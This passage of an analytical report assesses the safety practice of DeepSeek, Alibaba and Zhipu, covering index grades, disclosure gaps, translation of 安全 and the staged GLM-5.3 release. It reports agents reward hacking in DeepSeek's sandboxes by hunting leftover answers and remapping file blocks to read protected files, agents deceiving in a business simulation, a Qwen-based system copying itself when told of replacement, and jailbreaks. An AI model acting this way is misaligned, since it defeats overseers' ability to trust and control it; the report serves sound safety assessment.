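Alibaba got a D- on governance and Zhipu got an F, although the Institute reports that Alibaba retaliated against a sexual assault whistleblower and reports no such case at Zhipu. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat companies with no record. Some found "not much to evaluate" at Zhipu and DeepSeek, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation.

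### What answering the survey changed

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey for either the December 2025 or the July 2026 edition. In July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also answered, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Zhipu's survey answers clarified its record but did not always improve it. In December the Institute praised Zhipu for letting outside evaluators publish their results without censorship and for its willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In July 2026 Zhipu said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. This is more informative than the blanks for DeepSeek and Alibaba, but Zhipu's risk assessment grade was no higher than theirs. The change between the two surveys could also have contributed to Zhipu's fall from D+ to F in that domain.

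Taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Zhipu, which took part, got the same D in that category as Alibaba, which did not, so taking part can't have counted for much. The Institute did describe Zhipu as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with some meaningful arrangements for responding to incidents.

Reviewers may have given Alibaba some of that credit because of a mistake in the grading sheet. Alibaba sent no survey, but its entry on incidents includes a survey answer describing a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live emergency drill, a named incident commander and round-the-clock staffing. The answer probably came from Zhipu, whose entry is directly above. The Institute says it can't verify these claims.

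### Does the index apply the wrong norms to Chinese companies?

The Future of Life Institute raised the main objection to its own index. The July 2025 edition of the *AI Safety Index* noted that it scored companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are "far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture". It added that China already regulated advanced AI, so companies there had less need to govern themselves than companies in the United States and Britain, which had no such law on frontier AI. None of the six reviewers for that edition worked in China.

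The problem is clearest in the information-sharing indicators. Five of the ten record whether a company has joined a voluntary initiative: the G7's reporting process, the European Union's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the Institute's survey, and a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. None of the five is Chinese. A company that reports to Chinese regulators and files its services as required gets no credit for doing so under these indicators. The existential safety domain is even more demanding, since the Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it.

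The Institute has since added explanations of Chinese laws, standards and drafts to its grading sheets, so that reviewers can judge a company in the context of the rules it works under. Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, joined the panel for the December 2025 edition and stayed for the next. His presence makes it less likely that the panel misunderstood Chinese practice, but he is one of seven reviewers, and his grades are confidential.

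Chinese companies also get credit for obeying the law. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek all have a "Yes" for watermarking because a national standard in force since 2025 requires companies to label AI-generated content. Anthropic, which has no such legal duty, has "None found". The Institute writes that the three Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". If that is right, the index gives them some points for what their government does, and their own practice might deserve lower grades.

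The objection holds only where Chinese rules cover what companies would otherwise govern themselves. They do this for labelling and some aspects of privacy, but the Institute found no binding national rule that defines how a company should assess frontier risk. A Shenzhen regulation requires advance assessment of high-risk applications, but it doesn't apply to companies in Beijing or Hangzhou. A draft Shanghai standard mentions biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but it isn't binding. Because the rules that companies would rely on for frontier risk don't yet exist, the F for risk assessment is much easier to defend than a low mark for failing to sign a European code.

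The reviewers also wrote that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI, and the Institute gave Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek this criticism in identical words. The criticism is persuasive on testing, because a developer has access to its model long before any regulator does and can test it without waiting for an order.

The criticism is less persuasive on when to slow down or stop. The same edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, says in the web summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies have backed away from releasing systems only with adequate safety measures. A Chinese executive could reasonably answer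 that companies' promises to restrain themselves aren't worth much and that the state should decide when to stop, though this answer is weaker because the state hasn't said what it would do.

### What a grade measures

A grade combines expert judgement of a company's visible safety work with its models' results on public tests. It is most useful as a guide to how much a company discloses. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, must assume official reports are truthful, and can't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft. It also thinks it may undervalue safety culture, which is rarely documented.

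The scale's description of an F for risk assessment includes both "no credible assessment" and "serious harm uncontrolled", but DeepSeek's sheet shows only that the company has published no assessment. If DeepSeek tests its models privately, as the South China Morning Post's source claimed, the sheet would look the same, so the F doesn't show that the company skips such tests.

A grade also applies to particular models at a particular time. The July 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June, so Zhipu's 0.88 does not reflect its later release of GLM-5.2 or its decision to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished its safety evaluations. The Institute describes the index as biannual, so a later edition could take both into account. DeepSeek may not appear in later editions. It had no model among the ten most capable when the Institute chose companies in April, but the Institute kept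 it for "one additional iteration" because DeepSeek was still investing in advanced research.

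## What language, access and politics keep out of view

Many of the low marks that Chinese developers receive come from blank entries, like those on DeepSeek's grading sheet in the AI Safety Index. A blank can mean that the company didn't do the work, kept it secret, or published the results where the assessor didn't look.

### Disclosures that English searches miss

In July 2026, shortly before the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Tsinghua University's College of AI opened an AI safety hub in Beijing. Nathan Labenz attended the full-day launch. The hub's five founding board members include a European professor who is moving to Beijing. Speakers named Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two centres for AI safety researchers, as models for the hub. According to the notes for Labenz's podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, extensive searches in English and Chinese found no English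 coverage of the launch, only an announcement in Chinese.

The hub belongs to a university, so its launch is not evidence of any company's practice. But its organisers wanted foreign researchers to come and still left almost no trace in English. Companies have less reason to make their safety work easy for foreigners to find. They may describe it in a regulatory filing, in a letter to staff, or on WeChat, where foreign search engines find little. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, announced one of the company's most significant safety plans in an internal letter on 11 July 2026.

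Chinese names can be hard to search for even in English sources. The automatic transcript of Labenz's episode spells Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, as "Zhao Boen" and Zhipu as "Jipu", so searches for the correct spellings would miss those passages.

An assessor can reduce these problems with little effort by searching for the Chinese names (智谱 for Zhipu, 深度求索 for DeepSeek) and recording which languages and sites the search covered. An assessor who doesn't read Chinese can honestly report only "no English disclosure found", which is a much weaker finding than "no disclosure found". Zhipu is easier to check than DeepSeek because its shares trade in Hong Kong, where listed companies file in English as well as Chinese.

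### One word for safety and security

Concordia writes "safety/security" where it can't tell which sense of 安全 (*anquan*) a company means, and the choice of translation can change a finding. For example, a release note might include the sentence 模型已通过安全评估 (invented here, but ordinary). An assessor who reads it as "The model has passed a safety evaluation" might credit the company with testing for dangerous capabilities. The sentence can also mean "The model has passed a security assessment", and Article 17 of the 2023 Measures uses the same term, 安全评估, for the assessment, mostly of content, that goes with a company's filing. Both translations are correct, but the second gives no reason to think that the company tested for frontier risk.

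In his letter, for example, Tang called one part of Zhipu's strategy 极致安全治理, which some have translated as "Extreme Safety Governance". An English reader could easily take that to mean the governance of extreme risks. But 极致 describes how far the company will go, not the kind of risk, and Inferential Gap prefers "safety governance to the highest standard".

The rest of the passage is better evidence of what Tang meant. He planned to commit around ten billion to mechanistic interpretability, research into how a model works internally, and wrote that work on superalignment must keep pace with work on superintelligence. Both subjects concern whether people can understand and control a model, so "safety" is the right word. The letter doesn't name a currency. Inferential Gap presumes yuan, which makes the sum about $1.5 billion rather than $10 billion.

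The Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so it helps to keep the original phrase next to the translation and look at details such as which test the company ran, on which model and with what result. If the company gives no details, "安全 assessment, type unknown" is a more accurate entry than either English word.

### Tests, interviews and websites

There is no public sign that a foreign body has tested a Chinese developer's model before launch. Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 came closest to outside testing, but some customers already had access to the model when the company announced that security partners would evaluate it. In its launch post, Zhipu identified the partners only as "several security teams in China", so outsiders can't ask them what they tested.

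When a developer opens a hosted service before publishing the weights, outsiders have a short time to test the model before the weights are released. Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 service 11 days before it published the weights, and the British and American institutes released their cyber results in between. Inferential Gap attributes the delay to technical reasons, not safety. Other testers can still prepare their tests in advance and use a similar gap. The developer would not have to wait for their results, but the results would at least arrive before it released the weights, which cannot be undone.

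Interviews pose a different problem, because the people who hear the frankest accounts of company practice often can't publish them. Labenz met senior leaders of a large Chinese technology company, including its general counsel and head of AI security, who insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks such as chemical and biological weapons. He chose to follow the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they hear but not who said it, so assessors can't attribute the statement to a company. He also couldn't attend some closed dialogues between Chinese and foreign experts, because the participants would have been more comfortable without a podcaster.

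An assessor can still use an off-record statement as a lead by asking the company to publicly confirm one checkable detail, such as the name of a test and the model it covered. The Future of Life Institute makes similar requests in its survey, which Zhipu has answered.

The podcast's production team tried to open the CAC's online filing system, which should show which AI services regulators have approved, but the connection failed. They suspected the site blocks automated or foreign visitors, though one failed attempt can't establish that. The CAC also publishes lists of approved services on its main website, including one in January 2026, and a colleague in China may be able to open the filing system. Until someone does, the entry for a service should be "not checked", because "not filed" would imply that the company broke the law.

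### The claim about DeepSeek's unpublished tests

Employees of Chinese labs also have no known channel for reporting dangers to outsiders, so information about internal testing tends to come from anonymous sources. The most important example is a September 2025 report in the South China Morning Post, in which one unnamed person said that DeepSeek had evaluated its models internally for frontier risks.

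If this is true, DeepSeek's blank entries partly reflect a decision not to publish. We still wouldn't know whether the tests were any good, because a team could count a public multiple-choice quiz on virology as a frontier risk evaluation.

A sceptic who co-wrote a paper on Chinese AI regulation puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art dangerous capability evaluations internally at less than one in five, and he objects to the secrecy even if it does. His estimate is compatible with the newspaper source's claim, because DeepSeek could be running far less advanced tests. The two disagree only if the source meant tests as thorough as those of the leading American companies, and nothing in the claim suggests that.

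Other evidence about DeepSeek's safety testing is mixed. DeepSeek says publicly that it runs safety evaluations and attack tests, and the Future of Life Institute credited it in 2025 with helping to set standards for frontier risks. But a published jailbreak for V3.2 still worked on V4-Pro, which is hard to reconcile with thorough testing of safeguards. DeepSeek might measure dangerous capabilities more carefully than it tests refusals, since these are separate tasks, but outsiders have no evidence that it does.

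DeepSeek could disclose which risks it tested for, when it ran the tests and on which model versions, without revealing anything hazardous. This would show whether the tests exist and whether they came before release. An assessor who contacts the company should ask for this information before asking for scores.

### Politics on both sides

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in 2025, so American companies need a licence to supply it with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Inferential Gap argues that the listing also makes it harder for Zhipu to join international safety dialogues and research, because Western organisations fear legal trouble and bad publicity. The paper doesn't name any organisation that turned Zhipu away, but the effect is plausible.

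Zhipu's listing under US export controls makes its lack of outside testing before release harder to interpret, because some of the best-known testers are American and might have refused the work. But Zhipu could have commissioned a tester elsewhere, and it has kept answering the Future of Life Institute's surveys since the listing. An assessor can ask Western testers whether Zhipu approached them, and can test Zhipu's published weights without dealing with the company. Inferential Gap recommends that the US government clarify that export controls don't cover most frontier safety knowledge.

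The US government also limits exports of its most advanced chips to China and accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through "industrial-scale distillation", according to World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想*. Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. The accusation gives developers a reason to publish less about their training data, and the same caution could make their safety reports less detailed.

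Restrictions can also hinder testing of American models. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models for several weeks, World Journal reports. A tester in Beijing or London who depended on that access couldn't have compared these models with a Chinese one then.

CAISI's testing mandate comes from the White House, and politics also affects what it publishes. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publishing evaluation reports while the government carried out a new executive order. Yet CAISI published results on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and on GLM-5.3 in September. Either the pause was short or it didn't cover Chinese models. If it covered only American models, the public record would be tilted against China even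 if every test was fair. The executive order also sets up a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, so outsiders may not see some future American results.

Chinese assessors have their own interests, since Concordia AI and CAICT have ties to the companies. Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast, though he paid for his own trip. Assessors can't remove these interests, but they can give more weight to findings that go against them, such as Concordia's low safety scores for Chinese models or CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack.

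Self-censorship is harder to correct for because it leaves no record. A Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told Labenz that his colleagues don't really read *AI 2027*, an American scenario about advanced AI and US-China rivalry, because it is "too political". Official censorship also hides information. People in Beijing told Labenz that a small plane had hit a building there and that censors had removed the news from the Chinese internet. If censors can remove news of a plane crash, a lack of news about AI accidents in China is weak evidence that none occurred. Assessors should look in sources that are less likely to be censored, such as technical papers, foreign victims' reports and vulnerability databases. Alibaba's researchers, for instance, described their agent's cryptocurrency mining in a paper.

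### What the autumn 2026 talks offer

The US and Chinese governments could ease some of these problems by testing models together, or at least by agreeing on methods. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the dialogue, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

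On 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would mean sharing methods, not test results or access to unreleased models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' account of his remarks, in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions no agreement on testing. The military agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent also called Chinese models "dangerous"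 and said that American labs' technological lead was the best defence against them, which gives little reason to expect Washington to share much about its own tests soon.

The incident channel could eventually produce better evidence. But Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at a consultancy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need to adopt domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Neither step would make the reports public.

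Asia Society sees a deeper obstacle in that neither government has a body with both the expertise to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. CAISI has the expertise but can't stop a release, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator. Earlier talks, in Geneva in May 2024, relied on diplomats and security officials without that expertise, and the channel did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants third parties to gain such weapons. It considers cyber more sensitive because of Chinese operations against American infrastructure and American concern about intellectual property theft.

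Even a modest exchange would help outside assessors if the two sides agreed on a common set of tests. CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab could then run them on the same model, and any difference in their results would be easier to explain. As of late November 2026, they have announced nothing of this kind.

### Why the companies say little

Labenz says in his episode that Concordia's 2026 report is the source for the count of five companies in ten that publish safety evaluations, which the episode notes alone leave unclear. Concordia reviewed ten major companies, and even those five don't necessarily publish an evaluation with every release. In May 2026, Inferential Gap reviewed the latest release documents of eight leading developers and found no safety evaluation results, though its footnote lists only seven documents, none from Alibaba. The two findings are compatible, because a company can publish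 results for one model and none for the next.

Labenz's best guess is that the companies see setting safety standards as the government's job, and that publishing their own might even look disrespectful. He heard that they talk to regulators weekly and sometimes daily. Regulators also held back chatbot launches for about six months in 2023 while they wrote the rules, so companies know that regulators decide. His guess fits the general pattern but doesn't fit Zhipu well, since Zhipu signed the Seoul promise to publish a framework and later helped write one with Concordia.

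Tight budgets explain a lack of testing better than a lack of publication, because publishing the result of a completed test takes very little money or computing power. Leaders at Alibaba and DeepSeek have named scarce computing power as a main reason their models trail American ones, and safety work uses some of that power. According to Inferential Gap, OpenAI's system for applying its safety policies has taken up to 16% of the total computing power for some launches. Export controls make the shortage worse, which critics of Chinese safety practice rarely mention when they support the controls. Labenz's impression that large, established companies do more safety work than start-ups also fits the budget explanation.

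Chinese lab staff often told Inferential Gap that whoever deploys an open model is responsible for its misuse. Some also reason that American companies have already offered models of similar ability for months without disaster. Labenz compares this to Meta's attitude when it released its Llama models. The argument is getting weaker as the lag shrinks, especially in cyber, where UK AISI put it at four to seven months. It is also weak because American companies can monitor and filter what people do with their closed models.

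Public pressure is also weak. In survey figures from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, 83% of people in China agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in the United States. This is only indirect evidence, because the question doesn't measure whether people want safety reports. More directly, an independent safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 got little attention in the Chinese press and no response from Moonshot. China also lacks the network of advocacy groups and safety-minded job applicants that can embarrass an American lab.

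Foreign pressure might work better. Inferential Gap expected several Chinese companies to hurry to meet the European Union's rules for the most capable models before enforcement began in August 2026. SemiAnalysis's October count shows no rush of published tests, but companies could satisfy much of the European requirement by sending documents to regulators without publishing them.

### A rule for reading silence

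Silence should lower an assessor's opinion of a company to the extent that a company which had done the work would have said so. Let *s* be the chance that a company which did the work would publish nothing. A company that didn't do it also publishes nothing, unless it invents results. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the silence = odds before × *s*

where the odds are the chance that the company did the work divided by the chance that it didn't. The table starts from a 50% chance. The values of *s* are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

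| What the assessor knows | Assumed *s* | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The company promised to publish this, and the deadline has passed | 0.20 | 17% |
| The company published the same kind of result for an earlier model | 0.30 | 23% |
| The company made no promise, and its peers rarely publish | 0.85 | 46% |
| The assessor couldn't search where the result would be | 1.00 | 50% |

In the first two cases, the assessor should lower the judgement a lot because of the silence. In the third, the assessor should lower it by only a few points and report a wide range, because the company's practice could be anything from no testing to thorough testing. In the fourth, the assessor has learned nothing and should keep the original estimate.

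The reasons for silence affect different parts of the calculation. If companies leave safety standards to the government, those that test are less likely to publish their results, so *s* goes up. A shortage of computing power makes testing less likely, so the starting estimate that a company tests should be lower. An assessor who uses one explanation to excuse all silence will be too generous to the companies.

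By this rule, DeepSeek's silence proves little. With *s* at 0.85, silence alone would lower an estimate to 20% only if it had started at about 23%. The sceptic who arrives at 20% must therefore be relying mainly on an already low opinion of DeepSeek's testing, or on a belief that a company with excellent tests would have published them. The anonymous report raises the estimate. If such a report is twice as likely to appear when a company tests as when it doesn't, the odds double, and 46% becomes 63%. That figure covers tests of any quality, so the probability of state-of-the-art tests could be much lower.

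Repeated silence adds less evidence than it seems to, because a single policy of not publishing can explain all of it. If a company publishes nothing about ten models in a row, an assessor shouldn't multiply the odds by *s* ten times.

All of this concerns what the company did. When judging how open the company is, an assessor who has searched properly and found nothing published can count that fully against it, whatever the reason. The same applies to anyone deciding whether to use a model, because they can't rely on unpublished results.

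The value of *s* can also change. Zhipu raised around $4 billion in a share placement in the summer of 2026, and its staff have publicly endorsed testing open models with their safeguards removed. If Zhipu publishes nothing about such a test for its next open model, an assessor should use a much lower *s* than for its earlier releases.

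## DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu assessed on the combined evidence

In 2026 all three companies produced new evidence about their safety practice, though little of it was in anything labelled a safety report. DeepSeek described how its agents cheat during training, researchers linked to Alibaba described an agent that mined cryptocurrency, and Zhipu withheld a model's weights because the model was good at hacking. Older documents and outside tests provide some of the remaining evidence.

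### DeepSeek

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of its safety testing in its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025. The company added safety material during peer review. It tested R1 on public safety benchmarks, in many languages and against jailbreaks, and compared it with other companies' models. It judged R1 moderately safe on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with DeepSeek's "risk control system", a filter that a developer can run on a hosted service. It also warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce instructions for making explosives.

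These results went through peer review, which few model reports do, so they deserve some credence. But DeepSeek published them eight months after releasing R1's weights, and the better rating applies only when the model runs behind the filter. People who downloaded R1 got the version whose safety DeepSeek rated as moderate and that Cisco jailbroke on all 50 attempts. The tests mainly covered harmful content, so they don't show whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon.

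DeepSeek did not repeat the exercise in its V4 technical report, where Inferential Gap found no safety evaluation results. When a company stops publishing a kind of result, the rule for reading silence would normally lower a 50% estimate that it ran the tests to 23%. That seems too harsh here, because DeepSeek expanded its R1 disclosure while answering reviewers, and nobody reviews a report that a company posts with a launch. The R1 paper is therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek publishes unprompted, and the milder assumption, which leaves the estimate at 46%, is easier to defend. V4-Pro also refused every direct request for help with weapons in FAR.AI's test, so DeepSeek had worked on refusals, though an old jailbreak still got past them.

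The best new evidence concerns agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which DeepSeek trains and tests them. DeepSeek posted the paper in September as a preprint, without peer review, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed last among more than 130 authors. DSec creates sandboxes, which are isolated environments where an agent can run code and use tools without affecting other systems. According to the Chinese technology writer 克雷西 (2026), in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名*, DSec offers four kinds, from a bare environment for running a single function to a full virtual machine with its own copy of Windows or macOS. Agents that practise cyberattacks get a virtual machine, because a lighter sandbox might let them crash the computer that hosts it.

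Some agents found ways to score without doing the task, which is the reward hacking in the headline of DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026). They searched the files that the platform uses to manage sandboxes and found leftover answers there. After DeepSeek restricted access, some agents tried a more elaborate method, according to 金融界's *DeepSeek新论文介绍智能体训练评测沙箱平台DSec，披露智能体会通过非预期渠道获取答案* (2026). They swapped the file system's records of which disk blocks belong to which file, so that the contents of a protected file would appear under another one that they could open. 金融界 labels its article as AI-generated, which makes it weaker evidence than Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme, just like their US rivals*. Reuters gives the same general picture and adds that agents tried to forge user requests.

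DeepSeek responded by monitoring agents more closely, tightening access and reducing the reward for cheating. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek披露智能体训练平台 提升效率并降低失控风险* quotes the company as writing that agents carrying out tasks are "not trustworthy" in its experience, and that no single mechanism can prevent all their misbehaviour. The press accounts describe the kinds of cheating but not how often they happened. DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, so even a trick that worked in one sandbox out of 10,000 would succeed about 300 times daily.

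DeepSeek had practical reasons for this work. An agent that copies an answer learns nothing useful, and one that damages a shared system spoils other agents' tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a later model, lists containing misbehaving agents and data-centre capacity among the company's main bottlenecks. The commercial motive doesn't make the controls less useful, since a sandbox that keeps an agent away from an answer file may also make it harder for the agent to get out. However, DSec protects only DeepSeek's own computers, so someone who downloads the model and runs agents on it gets none of these controls.

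DeepSeek's protections against misuse are weak. We have high confidence in this because several independent testers agree. DeepSeek probably takes the containment of agents in training seriously. Our confidence in that is moderate because the evidence is the company's own account, though the account is specific and rather unflattering. Outsiders can't know whether DeepSeek tests for dangerous capabilities before a release. Based on one anonymous report that it does, we put the odds at slightly better than even, with low confidence.

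The missing information matters because the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about as good at finding software vulnerabilities as GLM-5.3, a model Zhipu considered so risky that it delayed releasing the weights. On CyberGym, a public test of this skill, Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5.3* reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.3% for V4 Pro. That gap is within the margin of error, which is nearly two points for each score with 1,507 tasks. Inferential Gap knew of no Chinese developer that had openly staged a release over safety before Zhipu did, and DeepSeek has given outsiders nothing similar from which to judge its own decision.

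### Alibaba

Alibaba is the hardest of the three to judge, because it releases many models and different groups in the company work on their safety. The Qwen team, which builds the models, published safety results with Qwen2 in 2024. It measured how often the model gave harmful answers about illegal acts, fraud, pornography and privacy, none of which is a frontier risk. Qwen2's largest version did about as well as GPT-4. For the much newer Qwen 3.5 Max, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of testing for any of the five dangerous capabilities listed on its grading sheet.

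The Qwen team has also released guard models, small models that check a larger model's prompts and answers. The Qwen3Guard family, from September 2025, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe. The controversial category lets each operator decide how strict to be. One version checks an answer while the larger model is writing it, so an operator can stop the answer partway. The list of unsafe subjects includes politically sensitive topics as well as violence and crime, so the tool serves Chinese content rules as well as broader safety.

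Alibaba's guard models are good evidence that it works on content safety. A company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights can run a guard model with it, but an attacker will leave the guard model out, so these models do very little to prevent the worst uses of Alibaba's open models.

Other Alibaba staff work on safety separately from the Qwen team. In September 2025, researchers from the company's AI governance group published Oyster-I, a Qwen model they had retrained to steer people who ask risky questions towards help instead of just refusing them. This is useful research, but the standard Qwen model doesn't include Oyster-I's training. The separate releases fit CAICT's general warning that safety staff in large companies struggle to coordinate with researchers. It is unclear whether the security staff can delay a Qwen release or are even consulted about it.

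Alibaba may be expanding its safety testing. Two people familiar with Chinese labs told Reuters that companies including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi had been building internal safety-evaluation teams. If Alibaba was still building its team in September 2026, its earlier releases were probably tested less thoroughly than one would expect from a company of its size. The sources didn't say how many people the teams have or which risks they cover.

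Outside testers found that Alibaba's models had the best average on one set of safety benchmarks but refused almost no hazardous virology questions. Reuters has also described studies of agents. In a simulated contest for business contracts, agents built on Qwen3-Max-Preview made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, compared with 84% for DeepSeek's model and 88% for Moonshot's. American models behaved similarly, so the study is weak evidence about Alibaba in particular. In March 2025 researchers at Fudan University reported that a system built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had copied itself to another computing environment after it found information that it would be replaced. Nobody had told it to copy itself, though the researchers had designed the experiment to look for such behaviour. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found no evidence that an agent running on a Chinese model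 had independently escaped to the wider internet.

The incident in which the Alibaba-linked agent ROME mined cryptocurrency during training is better evidence of conduct because it involved real systems. The researchers' disclosure reflects well on them. But the company's general cloud network security caught the agent, and would have done so whether or not the people training it were watching for such behaviour.

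Alibaba's content safety is probably competent (moderate confidence), since its own publications and several outside benchmarks support this. There is almost no evidence on whether it tests for frontier risks, and the odds that it does some testing are about even. That estimate deserves less confidence than the one for DeepSeek, because there isn't even an anonymous report that Alibaba has finished such a test.

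### Tang Jie's letter and Zhipu's record

Zhipu has made the largest promise, about 10 billion (presumably yuan) for interpretability research, in Tang Jie's July letter to staff. Tang wrote it at the end of a volatile week for Zhipu's shares, as a ban on sales by some early investors was expiring and the company was raising money from its share placement. Inferential Gap interprets the letter as an argument, aimed at investors as much as employees, for spending on fundamental research instead of pursuing near-term revenue.

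If the sum is in yuan, it would be more than a third of what the placement raised. Tang wrote of "resources on the order of ten billion", which leaves open how many years the spending would cover and whether it includes computing power that Zhipu would have bought anyway. Interpretability also needs computing power and researchers that Zhipu could use for capabilities work, so the company will constantly be tempted to move the money. Outsiders will be able to check some of the spending. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Zhipu hires many people for interpretability roles, and a company listed in Hong Kong has to publish accounts, though these may not show spending on one research subject. Some researchers doubt that interpretability will yield practical results, even if Zhipu spends the full sum.

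Zhipu's record on earlier promises is mixed. Tang and the chief executive, Zhang Peng, took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024 and signed statements there about red lines and about safety as a global public good. In 2025 Tang co-authored a position paper that proposed a conceptual framework for superalignment, which is a start, though the paper contained no experiments. The easiest promise to check was the safety framework due under the Seoul commitments, and the Seoul Tracker found none by the deadline.

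### The release of GLM-5.3, step by step

The release of GLM-5.3 is much better evidence than the letter because outsiders could observe it. Zhipu built the model from the same base as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills and behaviour. The company describes the model's cyber ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. Inferential Gap considers "emergent" misleading because Zhipu had added data and practice environments for finding vulnerabilities. Zhipu may have been surprised by how good the model became, but it had deliberately trained this skill.

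Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its cyber test results. The table gives the main results from the model card. The first two rows are percentages, and the last two are the number of tasks solved out of 869.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding vulnerabilities | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| ExploitBench, building working exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 |
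| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 | 105 | 36 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 70 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as the best American models but is much worse at turning them into attacks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that all the figures come from Zhipu. They look believable, at least for the older models, because the ExploitBench scores for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 match what the British and American institutes measured in July. However, Zhipu may have taken those two scores from elsewhere instead of running the test itself.

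Zhipu set the ExploitGym time limits according to how fast each model writes, which was 115 tokens (pieces of text) a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 could write about 830,000 tokens in two hours, while Kimi K3 needed almost six hours to write as many. When both models get roughly the same amount of text, GLM-5.3 leads by 105 tasks to 70, a much smaller lead than the 105 to 36 in the two-hour row. Speed matters to a real attacker, so Zhipu's method isn't wrong, but it favors fast models.

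GLM-5.3 was first available through Zhipu's own coding products, where Zhipu runs a classifier that looks for harmful cyber activity and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning. Neither comes with the weights. For people who run the model themselves, Zhipu relies on what it calls "deep safety alignment", extra training meant to make the model refuse abuse while still helping with defence and teaching. Zhipu has not published how often the hosted protections catch attacks or block legitimate users.

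The next step was testing by selected security partners in controlled settings, which Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes as a tiered access programme. Zhipu had already worked with several Chinese security teams before the launch, but those teams used the model to find flaws in other people's software, which doesn't test the model's safeguards. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the search found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and only 53 of the vulnerabilities were public at launch. Zhipu later took down its public ledger of these findings, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

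IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Zhipu released the weights on the evening of 28 August. That was exactly two weeks after the launch, as Zhipu had announced, although KIberblick wrote that the date had slipped. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) also describes the promise as kept. The licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This covers large cloud providers but not a small group that downloads the weights to attack somebody.

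Zhipu's model card had no safety results in early September, about a week after the weights came out. It gave cyber scores, coding scores and detailed test settings, but no refusal rates, jailbreak tests or findings from the security partners. It also explained how Zhipu had stopped the model from cheating on benchmarks, by removing leftover project history and limiting which websites it could reach. So the company had the staff and the habit of documenting tests carefully, and it chose to document capability rather than safety. The card showed 410,074 downloads in the previous month. Downloads aren't the same as users, but nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

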